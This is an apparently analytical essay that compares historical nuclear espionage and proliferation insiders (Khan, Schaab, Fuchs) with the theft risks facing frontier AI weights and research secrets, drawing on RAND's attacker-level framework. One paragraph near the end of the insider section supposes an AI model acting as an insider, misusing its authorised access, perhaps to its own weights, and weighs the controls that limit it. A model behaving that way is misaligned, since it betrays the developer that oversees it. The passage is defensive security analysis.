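# What illicit nuclear proliferation networks reveal about the security of frontier model weights

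## What a bomb programme needs and what an AI model consists of

An illicit nuclear proliferation network is a group of people and firms that supplies nuclear weapons technology outside legal trade. The best known formed around A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Such networks drew on insiders, middlemen and suppliers who did not know who their real customers were. Governments have spent decades trying to stop them, with some failures.

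Developers of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, now have a related worry about theft. A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and the result is a file that works just as well when copied. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where progress would most strengthen AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came top for importance. Nuclear history can help with this only where model files behave like the things a bomb programme needs, and they don't always.

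### Material, machines, designs and people

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a substance whose atoms can split in a fast chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A programme also needs machines to make the material, design information for both the machines and the weapon, and people skilled enough to get all of it working.

Uranium-235, the useful form, makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons programmes usually aim for about 90. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit a difference in mass of about one per cent, which is slow and expensive. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor makes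 it inside uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then separates it.

Lack of any of these can delay a programme, but the usual obstacle is material. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the first bombs, spent more than four-fifths of its money at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, received about 4 per cent. Universities and textbooks have since spread the basic physics, but building an enrichment plant or a production reactor is still a large industrial project.

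The gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. Uranium goes in as a gas. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall of the spinning cylinder, the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and the machine draws them off separately. One centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so a plant links many of them, each passing richer gas to the next. The Manhattan Project dropped the method in 1944 because other methods looked quicker, and the Soviet Union later made it work on a large scale. Centrifuges use far less energy than gaseous diffusion, the older method, and an operator can enlarge a plant by adding machines. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. The designs were worth stealing because the same kind of machine can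 serve a weapons programme.

### Weights, secrets and computers

A current AI model consists of an enormous list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with whatever the user types. Training adjusts the weights, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers without getting access to the weights.

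*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else an AI developer holds. The weights combine the results of the computing, data and research that went into training. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and three words make about four tokens). On those figures, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than ten trillion words of output. The prices are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using one is what matters for theft.

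According to RAND, a thief with the weights also needs the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the structure into which the numbers fit, and an expert might infer it from the weights. The computing power consists of servers with enough specialised chips to hold and run the model. The software is largely public, because everyone who runs an open-weight model needs it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that people run open-weight models on their own machines or on cloud accounts, and that stolen closed weights would pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations. The thief could remove the safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy.

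Model weights do not match any single item on the list of what a bomb programme needs. Like fissile material, they are the finished product of the long and expensive part of the work. But they can also be copied, as a drawing can, and enriched uranium cannot.

Algorithmic secrets are a different kind of asset: unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model better, held in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, divide them by the stage at which they apply:

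- before and during the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of selecting data;
- after it, when further training makes a raw model more capable or more usable;
- when the model is in service, where the gains are in speed, cost or quality of output.

Their definition excludes the weights, the raw data and anything already public. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year ahead needs roughly a third of the computing to reach the same performance.

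Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen algorithmic secret can improve every model the thief goes on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable. To use such a secret, the recipient must already have computing power, data and capable engineers. Algorithmic secrets are therefore similar to centrifuge drawings, which are very useful to a country with workshops and money but of little use to anyone else. It is also unclear how far a recipient could get without the makers' tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey.

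Weights and secrets also differ in size. In 2024, RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes and expected them to grow. It considered this an advantage for defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to detect or block. It also helps that few people need to read the whole file. Secrets lack these protections. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others take only a few sentences. Experts at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop pointed out that a compact, extremely valuable idea, such as the attention mechanism central to today's language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

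The two kinds of theft also differ in how the owner could detect them. A plant that holds enriched uranium measures its stock and keeps accounts, which international inspectors check in many countries. Measurement errors at large plants mean the accounts are never perfect, but a theft does leave less material behind. An advanced intruder can get in, copy a model's weights and leave without altering the file, as the trade news site SecurityWeek observed in its coverage of RAND's framework. Any trace will be in access logs and network traffic, and somebody has to be monitoring those to find it.

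| Item | Physical or copyable? | How large? | Who holds it? | Would its loss be noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Physical | Kilograms for a weapon | Governments and a few licensed firms | Usually, through accounts and inspections |
| Enrichment machines | Physical | A plant full of machines | Enrichment firms, state programmes, parts makers | A missing machine, yes; parts sold to the wrong customer, often not |
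| Nuclear design information | Copyable | Drawings and documents | Laboratories, enrichment firms, contractors | Often not, since the original stays |
| Model weights | Copyable | Terabytes (2024 estimate) | The developer and whoever hosts the model | Only if someone spots the access or the outgoing data |
| Algorithmic secrets | Copyable, sometimes from memory | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Researchers, engineers, executives | Rarely |
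| AI chips and servers | Physical | Racks to run a model, data centres to train one | Developers, cloud firms, other buyers | A missing server, yes; one rented to a disguised user, often not |
| Skilled people (both fields) | Neither, though they can teach | Teams | Employers | A resignation, yes; advice on the side, no |

### Four pathways

Programmes with no right to nuclear technology have obtained it in four main ways. The first is through insiders, who misuse their authorised access. The second is state espionage, in which a government directs the theft through its own officers, recruited agents or hackers. The third is through intermediaries, the people or firms between a technology's source and its final user, such as a broker who orders parts and ships them on or a contractor who holds a copy of the drawings for legitimate work. The fourth is purchase under a false identity, in which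 the supplier sells willingly to a customer who lies about who is buying or what the goods are for.

Three questions separate them. Who had authorised access? Who directed the act? Who knew the true end use? Suppose a machine part turns up in a secret weapons programme:

- An employee of the manufacturer took it from the store and offered it to the programme. The person with the access also made the decision, so this is an insider case.
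- A foreign intelligence service had it stolen by people with no right to be in the building. None of the thieves had authorised access and a government gave the order, so this is state espionage.
- A trading company bought it legally and passed it on, knowing where it would end up. The trader had the access and the knowledge, and acted on a customer's order. That makes the trader an intermediary.
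- The manufacturer sold it to a company that gave an invented use. The manufacturer had the access, but only the buyer knew the end use, so this is a purchase under a false identity.

Knowledge of the end use distinguishes an intermediary from a deceived seller, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Many brokers have preferred not to ask what the goods were for. Many of the goods are also dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary and weapons-related uses, so an honest seller and a complicit one can leave identical paperwork.

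The same questions apply to AI, but developers of closed models do not ordinarily sell the weights, so a false customer is more likely to obtain chips, rented computing or access to the model than the weights themselves. A partner, however, may hold the weights. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five environments where weights need protection, and such a partner is in an intermediary's position.

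Real cases often combine pathways. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was both an insider and a state agent because he had authorised access to bomb designs and passed them to Soviet intelligence. Khan began as an insider and later used intermediaries and false descriptions to make purchases for Pakistan. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a real campaign against an AI company will typically combine several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. The four labels are best applied to single acts, because one theft may involve acts of several kinds.

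### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report looks at theft from the defender's side and lists 38 techniques in nine broad categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, gaining unusual access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. The first four concern ordinary digital security. Most of the nuclear pathways fall under the last two, which cover bribed or planted employees and vendors who hold access.

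The report then sorts attackers into five classes by the resources available for a single operation. It labels these operational capacities OC1 to OC5 and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class and level | Typical attacker | Upper scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
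| OC3 / SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access |
| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources |
| OC5 / SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources built up over decades |

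A system at any level from SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" an attacker at the matching OC level. At SL5, one could only "plausibly" claim that the system stops most OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 beside criminal gangs because a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, though not the same measures. Each class also includes the capacities of those below it. An employee who steals alone therefore belongs in OC3, but one recruited by a major intelligence service, such as Fuchs, belongs in OC4 or OC5.

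The whole scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, asked for feasibility scores from 1 to 5, and settled on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their views. The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, so agreement is lowest for the top two levels, where a comparison with nuclear espionage matters most. The 2026 sequel, with 20 experts, kept the attacker classes but built a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, because a company might sensibly hold its weights at level four and its secrets at level two. Those experts consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current security across the industry only as varied and possibly insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

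### Whether anyone has stolen a leading closed model

According to the same assessment, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Yet RAND stated in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means that an outsider broke in. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks appear to have come through intermediaries, and neither required anyone to defeat the developer's own defences.

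Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, resembles weight theft, but it produces an imitation and the stronger model's weights never leave the server. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had used distillation on a large scale against American models including Claude and GPT (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). RAND's 2024 list includes distillation because that report covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying.

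Criminals have also broken into firms that run models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks. The second came through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The thieves took billing records, credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. The published list of stolen data does not include weights, and one affected customer, Notion, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, which are free to download. Greig also reports a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to a model and resell it until someone cuts them off.

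The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that no gang has stolen a leading closed model than that no state has. A gang would probably try to sell or post the model, which would be hard to miss, but a state that wanted it for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them.

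## Insiders who took designs from their workplace

An insider may misuse authorised access to a building, a filing cabinet, a computer network or just a regular meeting, and someone who kept copies can misuse them years after leaving the job. Some definitions are wider, such as that of INSA, an American association for the intelligence and security industry, which also counts accidental mistakes and stolen credentials as insider risks. The narrower definition excludes a thief with a stolen password, who is an outsider, and an employee who leaves a laptop on a train, who is only careless.

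Insiders come in three main kinds:

- A volunteer takes information unprompted and offers it to a government or a buyer who had not asked for it.
- A leaver takes material along to a rival company, or to a new company of their own.
- A recruit acts because a state made an approach, with money, an appeal to loyalty, or threats.

How an insider can be caught depends on which kind they are. A leaver has a resignation date, so the employer knows when to look. A recruit has a handler, whom a security service may already be watching. A volunteer may have neither a resignation date nor a handler until after offering to help a government. If the government accepts, the volunteer starts working for it and becomes a recruit. A. Q. Khan probably took this route, although some at Urenco suspected that Pakistan had approached him first.

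### Khan's years at FDO

In May 1972 Khan, who had recently earned a doctorate in metallurgy, joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam. He was never on Urenco's own staff, but FDO did contract work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco.

Under Urenco's rules, Khan should not have got the job without approval from a joint committee of the three governments, which was required for anyone from a fourth country who would see Urenco's classified information. Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a 2010 book on nuclear smuggling that draws on a secret Dutch report, describes how FDO avoided the committee. The company said Khan would do only metallurgical research, and its experts "estimated" that he would see nothing sensitive enough to need the committee's approval. His supporters added that he wanted to settle in the West. The Dutch security service, the BVD, looked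 into him and found nothing suspicious. A ministry official then cleared him for low-level Dutch information, but not for any British or German information.

*The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, describes that clearance as "restricted" in one place and "secret" in another. But nobody disputes that FDO bypassed the committee. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, confirmed in a Commons debate that no one had ever sought the committee's approval (Hansard, 1979).

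Khan's access then grew well beyond his job, mostly because people liked him and found him useful. He brought colleagues small presents from his holidays in Pakistan. He became the materials expert for the whole Dutch centrifuge project and visited several of Urenco's suppliers. He also knew German, and in 1974 FDO asked him to help translate a backlog of German centrifuge documents. For this he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant at Almelo, working in a temporary building that staff called the "brain box". According to Albright, he could read scores of highly classified design and manufacturing documents there. Someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad. Time's *The Islamic Bomb* adds that plant officials caught him reading secret papers outside his assignment and asked FDO to take him back to Amsterdam.

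FDO also let him take documents home. He offered his wife as a translator, and the company accepted although she had no clearance. The Dutch radio programme Argos, which obtained the secret report, found in an appendix that the Khans' translation work included reports on the newest Dutch machine (VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) gives the passages).

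India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper and Mian, 2007) mentions two such letters that year. Bhutto noted in the margin, "He seems to be talking sense." S. A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, checked that Khan worked on centrifuges, and Khan met Bhutto over the Christmas holidays. Early in 1975 Pakistan began a secret centrifuge programme, and Khan, still employed at FDO, reportedly sent Butt design information and lists of suppliers on a regular basis.

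It is unclear whether Khan had been collecting information before he wrote to Bhutto. The British file contains no grounds for thinking so, and the Dutch investigators of 1979 considered it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him. Urenco officials speculated that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he started work. Albright cites a UCN employee who visited German and Swiss suppliers in 1974 and found that Khan had been making enquiries there too. These enquiries are suggestive, but they could have come after the September letter, so they don't show that he joined FDO as a spy.

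Most of the clues that exposed Khan came from outside FDO. In August 1975 Butt asked a manufacturer about equipment that another firm had developed specially for Urenco, and the manufacturer became suspicious. That autumn the Pakistani embassy placed an order with a French company, whose staff saw that it was based on a particular UCN report. UCN traced a connection to Khan. Its officials also overheard him asking suppliers odd questions at a trade fair in Basel in October. FDO moved him to less sensitive work and the BVD began to follow him, but by then he was careful, and its agents found no clear evidence of spying.

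On 15 December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday. He resigned by letter in January. FDO replied with a testimonial, regretting his departure and wishing him luck, "perhaps for the benefit of your country". Khan also wrote to Frits Veerman, a colleague who came to suspect him and later told the BVD what he knew, asking him to go into the office on a Saturday and empty Khan's filing cabinet, but Veerman refused.

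### What the Dutch inquiry could prove

The Dutch government did not try to establish what Khan had taken until 1979, after press reports about him. A working group of several ministries wrote a secret report that year, and parliament received an edited version in February 1980. The history website Kernenergie in Nederland quotes the public version. The group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but it found it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time as a result.

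The secret papers went further, at least on access. Argos quotes their conclusion that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed. The ministries released the report only in December 2005, according to the city archive site that hosts the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

The investigators could establish what Khan had been able to gather, but they could only infer what he took. They started more than three years after he had left. They could list the documents he had handled, but photocopying a drawing leaves the original in its folder, so they could not tell from the files which ones he had copied. The best evidence of what he took came from Pakistan, whose first two types of centrifuge were, according to Albright, duplicates of the Dutch and German machines whose designs Khan had seen.

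The criminal case against Khan collapsed. According to the Dutch archives inspectorate's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (Rijksarchiefinspectie, 2005), prosecutors decided in February 1981 to bring charges, and on 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. On 28 March 1985 an appeal court declared the summons void, overturning the conviction, because nobody could show that he had received the summons. The prosecutors then gave up, in August 1985 according to the inspectorate and in June 1986 according to Kernenergie in Nederland. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that they thought the events too long ago, while the Carnegie Endowment (2005) says they gave up because a summons could not be served on him in Pakistan.

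Dutch courts had meanwhile acquitted FDO and one of its fellow suppliers. When two of the original judges asked to see the Khan file in 2004, the archivist could not find it, and only the judgment and the appeal ruling survive. No conviction stands for what was probably the most damaging insider theft in the history of nuclear proliferation, so a count of insider thefts based on convictions would miss it.

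### Two German engineers and Iraq

Khan said he acted for his country, but Karl Heinz Schaab and Bruno Stemmler helped Iraq for money. Schaab and Stemmler had both worked on centrifuges at MAN, a German engineering company. exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a 2003 case study, describes how they became involved. Early in 1989, Stemmler told Schaab, his friend and former colleague, about a centrifuge research project at the University of Baghdad and a professorship he expected there. Schaab's company was struggling. The two men went on to supply Iraq with classified centrifuge documents, and Schaab also sold it machine parts.

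Schaab's job gave him authorised access to all of this. MAN authorised him in 1972 to handle secret centrifuge information, and he ran his department's filing of classified papers until 1980.

A German court convicted Schaab in 1993 of illegally exporting the parts, which it treated as a minor offence. The documents came to light only because Iraq, his customer, disclosed them. It decided to reveal much more about its nuclear programme, including Schaab's help, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. A senior Iraqi engineer explained that he had thought Schaab was already in jail. Schaab fled to Brazil, where he spent 15 months in prison and successfully fought extradition, then went home and pleaded guilty.

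In 1999 prosecutors charged Schaab with treason, but found that the law did not fit his case well. It had been written with ideological spies in mind, and Schaab had not wanted to harm Germany. Nearly all of the documents individually carried the lowest classification or none, but the prosecutors persuaded the court that the set as a whole deserved a higher one. The court sentenced Schaab to five years, but it counted each month he had spent in prison in Brazil as three, and German prisoners do not usually serve the last third of a sentence. He left court free and paid 80,000 Deutschmarks in fines and fees. Stemmler had died before the evidence came out.

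Stemmler's interviews from the early 1990s show how a respectable engineer can talk himself into helping Iraq. He said that the information was not classified, that the Iraqis only wanted reactor fuel, and that they would never get a centrifuge plant working anyway, though at other times he thought he had improved their design. The Iraqis made it easier by never mentioning weapons and giving their suppliers no occasion to ask. Schaab's lawyer, Michael Rietz, thought that a person had to stop near the beginning, before he was too deeply involved to back out safely. Fear of the courts can't have been much of a deterrent, since most German prosecutions over such sales to Iraq ended in dismissal, as Rietz observed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *German companies deliveries to areas of tension*.

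### What the employers got wrong

In 2014 two American scholars of nuclear security, Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, reported that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think the same is probably true of the rest, since in those cases nobody noticed that the material was missing. That finding concerns material, and designs are easier to take. Their guide is a catalogue of mistaken assumptions that organisations make about their own people, and the centrifuge cases illustrate several of them:

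- *A background check settles the matter.* The BVD found nothing against Khan when he was hired, and there may have been nothing to find. If India's test changed his mind, only a later check could have caught it, and nobody made one.
- *Staff follow the rules.* When the three governments reviewed Urenco's security in 1979, they judged the existing rules adequate in principle. FDO had simply not applied them.
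- *Someone will recognise a warning sign.* The UCN employee who came across Khan's enquiries at suppliers wondered whether FDO had a centrifuge project of its own. It did not occur to him that an FDO employee might be spying.
- *One barrier is enough.* Khan's clearance was the barrier. Once he was past it, neither FDO nor UCN had any procedure that limited what he could read.
- *Colleagues will speak up.* Several of the Germans who helped Iraq had colleagues who were reluctant to report them. The 2003 case study attributes this partly to a dislike of informers that the Nazi period and the East German secret police had left behind.

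*The Khan Affair* also describes a mistake specific to proliferation. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge technology, but the vetting was meant to protect classified information in general, not to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

These examples all come from failures, so they show how insiders succeeded but not how likely a careless employer is to have such an insider. Plenty of firms in the 1970s must have let staff take papers home without losing anything, and nobody has counted them. Still, FDO was careless more than once. In 1987 it emerged that two Czechoslovak trainees might also have had access to its secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards.

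### Employees of AI companies

The best documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year, taking more than 2,000 pages. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They were closest to algorithmic secrets and did not include model weights.

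While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

Google caught him late and partly by luck. In December 2023 it noticed more uploads and questioned him, and he said he had only wanted a record of his own work. He resigned a few weeks later. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched its past network logs only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

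Ding's lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them, but in January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so, and carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets. The prosecutors did not have to show that the Chinese government had asked him for anything. He seems to have been a leaver who hoped that a government would become a customer or a patron.

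Disputes between American AI companies have so far produced many allegations but few findings. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI as a precaution, without finding that he had stolen anything. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it described what the departing employees had done but very little that OpenAI had done. The judge allowed xAI to amend it.

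A court has to distinguish a rival that steals secrets from one that only hires good people. Engineers in California often change employers, and they are entitled to take their general skills with them. A company may also sue a competitor to discourage hiring, so a complaint is weak evidence of theft until someone has tested its claims.

### What carries over to AI developers

The central problem in the Khan affair was that he had wider access than his job required. The same problem applies to AI developers, though more to research secrets than to weights. A developer can limit who may read a weights file, but research is harder to divide up because people work faster when they can read each other's code and results. Google's openness, which Ding's lawyers tried to use in his defence, was presumably useful to Google most of the time, just as having a German speaker available was presumably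 useful to FDO. Narrower access would not have stopped Schaab, however, because he was in charge of the files.

His case also bears on how a developer labels its secrets. If individually harmless papers can together reveal a state secret, then a few hundred routine documents about training runs can together reveal a developer's secrets. A rule that protects only files marked as sensitive will not cover those documents.

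**Work at subcontractors.** FDO was a contractor, and so was the firm that employed Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's who later became one of his main suppliers. According to Slijper and Mian, that firm dismissed Slebos in 1976 after Urenco's management had complained three times that he kept appearing in places where he had no reason to be. Lamont told Parliament in June 1979 that Urenco's review that year covered its subcontracting arrangements (Hansard). Ding and Li worked directly for the companies they are said to have taken from. The AI evidence on outside parties comes from the leaks described earlier, in which Meta and Mistral lost control of weights they had given to outsiders. An employee of an AI developer's contractor could plausibly take weights as well, but no such case has been documented so far.

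Patriotism and money are motives in AI cases as they were in nuclear ones, and Ding may have had some of each. But the employee who takes material to a new job has hardly any counterpart in the nuclear cases. A centrifuge engineer in 1975 who wanted to profit from what he knew had few lawful employers to choose from, and selling to a foreign weapons programme meant living a secret life. An AI researcher can move to a competitor for more pay. That probably makes small thefts more common, since people can take some code to a new job without feeling like spies. It may also make the worst kind of theft less tempting, because somebody with money troubles has a legal way out that Schaab did not have.

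**Time to discovery.** Khan had been at FDO for more than three years before anyone acted on suspicions about him, and the Netherlands' partners learned of the breach only in 1979. The documents that Schaab and Stemmler sold stayed hidden for about six years. Google took some 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and xAI went to court about a month after the copying it alleges. Computer logs let Google reconstruct in days what Ding had copied, whereas Dutch investigators never managed to do this for Khan. But nobody read those logs until Google received a tip about an event in Beijing, and Khan similarly came to attention through a puzzled supplier. These intervals understate how long discovery takes, since they come only from insiders who were found out.

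An AI model could itself be the insider, a threat with no nuclear counterpart. Developers give models access to code, computers and internal documents so that they can write software and run experiments. A model that acted against its developer's wishes would be misusing authorised access, perhaps to the machines that store its weights. Many of the ways employers guard against human insiders, such as calling a previous employer or watching staff who have resigned, don't apply to a model. Many copies of it may also fail in the same way at the same time, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. In other ways a model is easier to guard against than Khan was, because the developer can test it before granting access, record every command it issues, and withdraw its permissions in seconds. These controls help little if an agent inherits the permissions of the engineer who started it, including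 many that its task does not require.

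## Agents and hackers working for states

As far as anyone has shown, Ding decided for himself what to take from Google. In state espionage, an intelligence service picks the target, tells its agents or hackers what it wants, and collects the result. The thief may have volunteered, but once a service takes charge, the theft has a state's resources behind it. The service can wait for years, run several people in one organisation without telling them about each other, check their reports against one another, and give them refuge if they have to flee.

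It is easier to prove that a state directed an agent than that it directed a hacker. An agent has a handler, and either of them may later confess. Hackers may be intelligence officers, contractors or freelancers hoping for a sale, and investigators usually have to infer who employs them. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. The description "tied to China" does not specify who ordered the breaches.

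### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932 and fled to Britain a year later. In 1941 he started work on the British bomb project, and within months he had contacted Soviet military intelligence through a fellow German communist. He went to the United States at the end of 1943 with a group of British scientists. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York, and from August 1944 he worked on the plutonium bomb in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He passed written accounts of both subjects to Harry Gold, an American chemist and Soviet courier. By June 1945 he had described the whole bomb. Fuchs said in his confession that he had thought the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He turned down the money Gold offered him.

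Theodore Hall was eighteen when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944. That October he went to New York on leave and, with a college friend, Saville Sax, looked for a Soviet representative who would take him seriously. His information concerned the plutonium bomb, which he knew from experimental work. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the weapon after the war.

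David Greenglass was an army machinist in a Los Alamos workshop. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of Soviet sources in New York, recruited him late in 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass could supply rough sketches, the names of colleagues and whatever he picked up in conversation, and historians rate his information far below that of the two physicists. He sympathised with communism and looked up to Rosenberg, and he also accepted $500 from Gold.

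The two most valuable spies both volunteered, as Khan probably did thirty years later. But the Soviet Union also planted at least one man, George Koval, who was born in Iowa. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army then drafted him and gave him a job in radiation safety at Oak Ridge.

### Why vetting and compartments failed

MI5, the British security service, had known since 1934 that the German consul in Bristol had called Fuchs a communist. It gave the claim little weight because the Nazi government said the same about a great many refugees. The bomb project also badly needed physicists. MI5 cleared Fuchs more than once, and when he left for America, the US Army accepted the British assurance without investigating him itself. Hall was so young that he hardly had a past to check. The Army did look for communists, but it overlooked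 left-wing connections in people it could not do without, including Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted workers to know only what their jobs required, which kept most of the more than 100,000 of them from learning what they were making. Oppenheimer argued that physicists could not solve the design problems under such a rule, and Groves relented enough to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss each other's work at a weekly meeting. AI developers face the same argument over access to research code.

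Stricter compartments would not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed to know the design to do his calculations. Compartments did limit what Greenglass could learn, but a state can partly overcome them by having agents in several. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, and their separate accounts of the same bomb reassured Soviet officials, who worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information.

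### Venona

In 1943 the US Army began a project, later known as Venona, to decrypt cables that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers had sent between the United States and Moscow. Nobody could have broken the cipher if the Soviets had used it properly, but a Soviet factory had printed some of the key pages twice. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, read part of a cable from 1944 and found a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb.

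Most agents appeared in the cables under code names, so the FBI had to identify them from scraps of information about their jobs, travel and relatives. It settled on Fuchs in September 1949, partly because one cable concerned a paper he had written. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb on 29 August.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years. His confession helped the FBI find Gold. Gold had collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip in June 1945, so he could lead the FBI to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. The United States executed Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in 1953. Hall went free, although a cable from November 1944 gave his real name. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government was unwilling to reveal its codebreaking in court. The public learned about him only after the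 US National Security Agency (NSA) released the cables in 1995.

Venona caught some spies and missed others largely by chance. By the NSA's count, the codebreakers read about half of the cables the main Soviet intelligence service sent in 1944 and under 2 per cent of those from 1945. Moscow knew about the project early because William Weisband, one of the Army's linguists, was a Soviet agent. Koval's spying became public in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous medal. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer.

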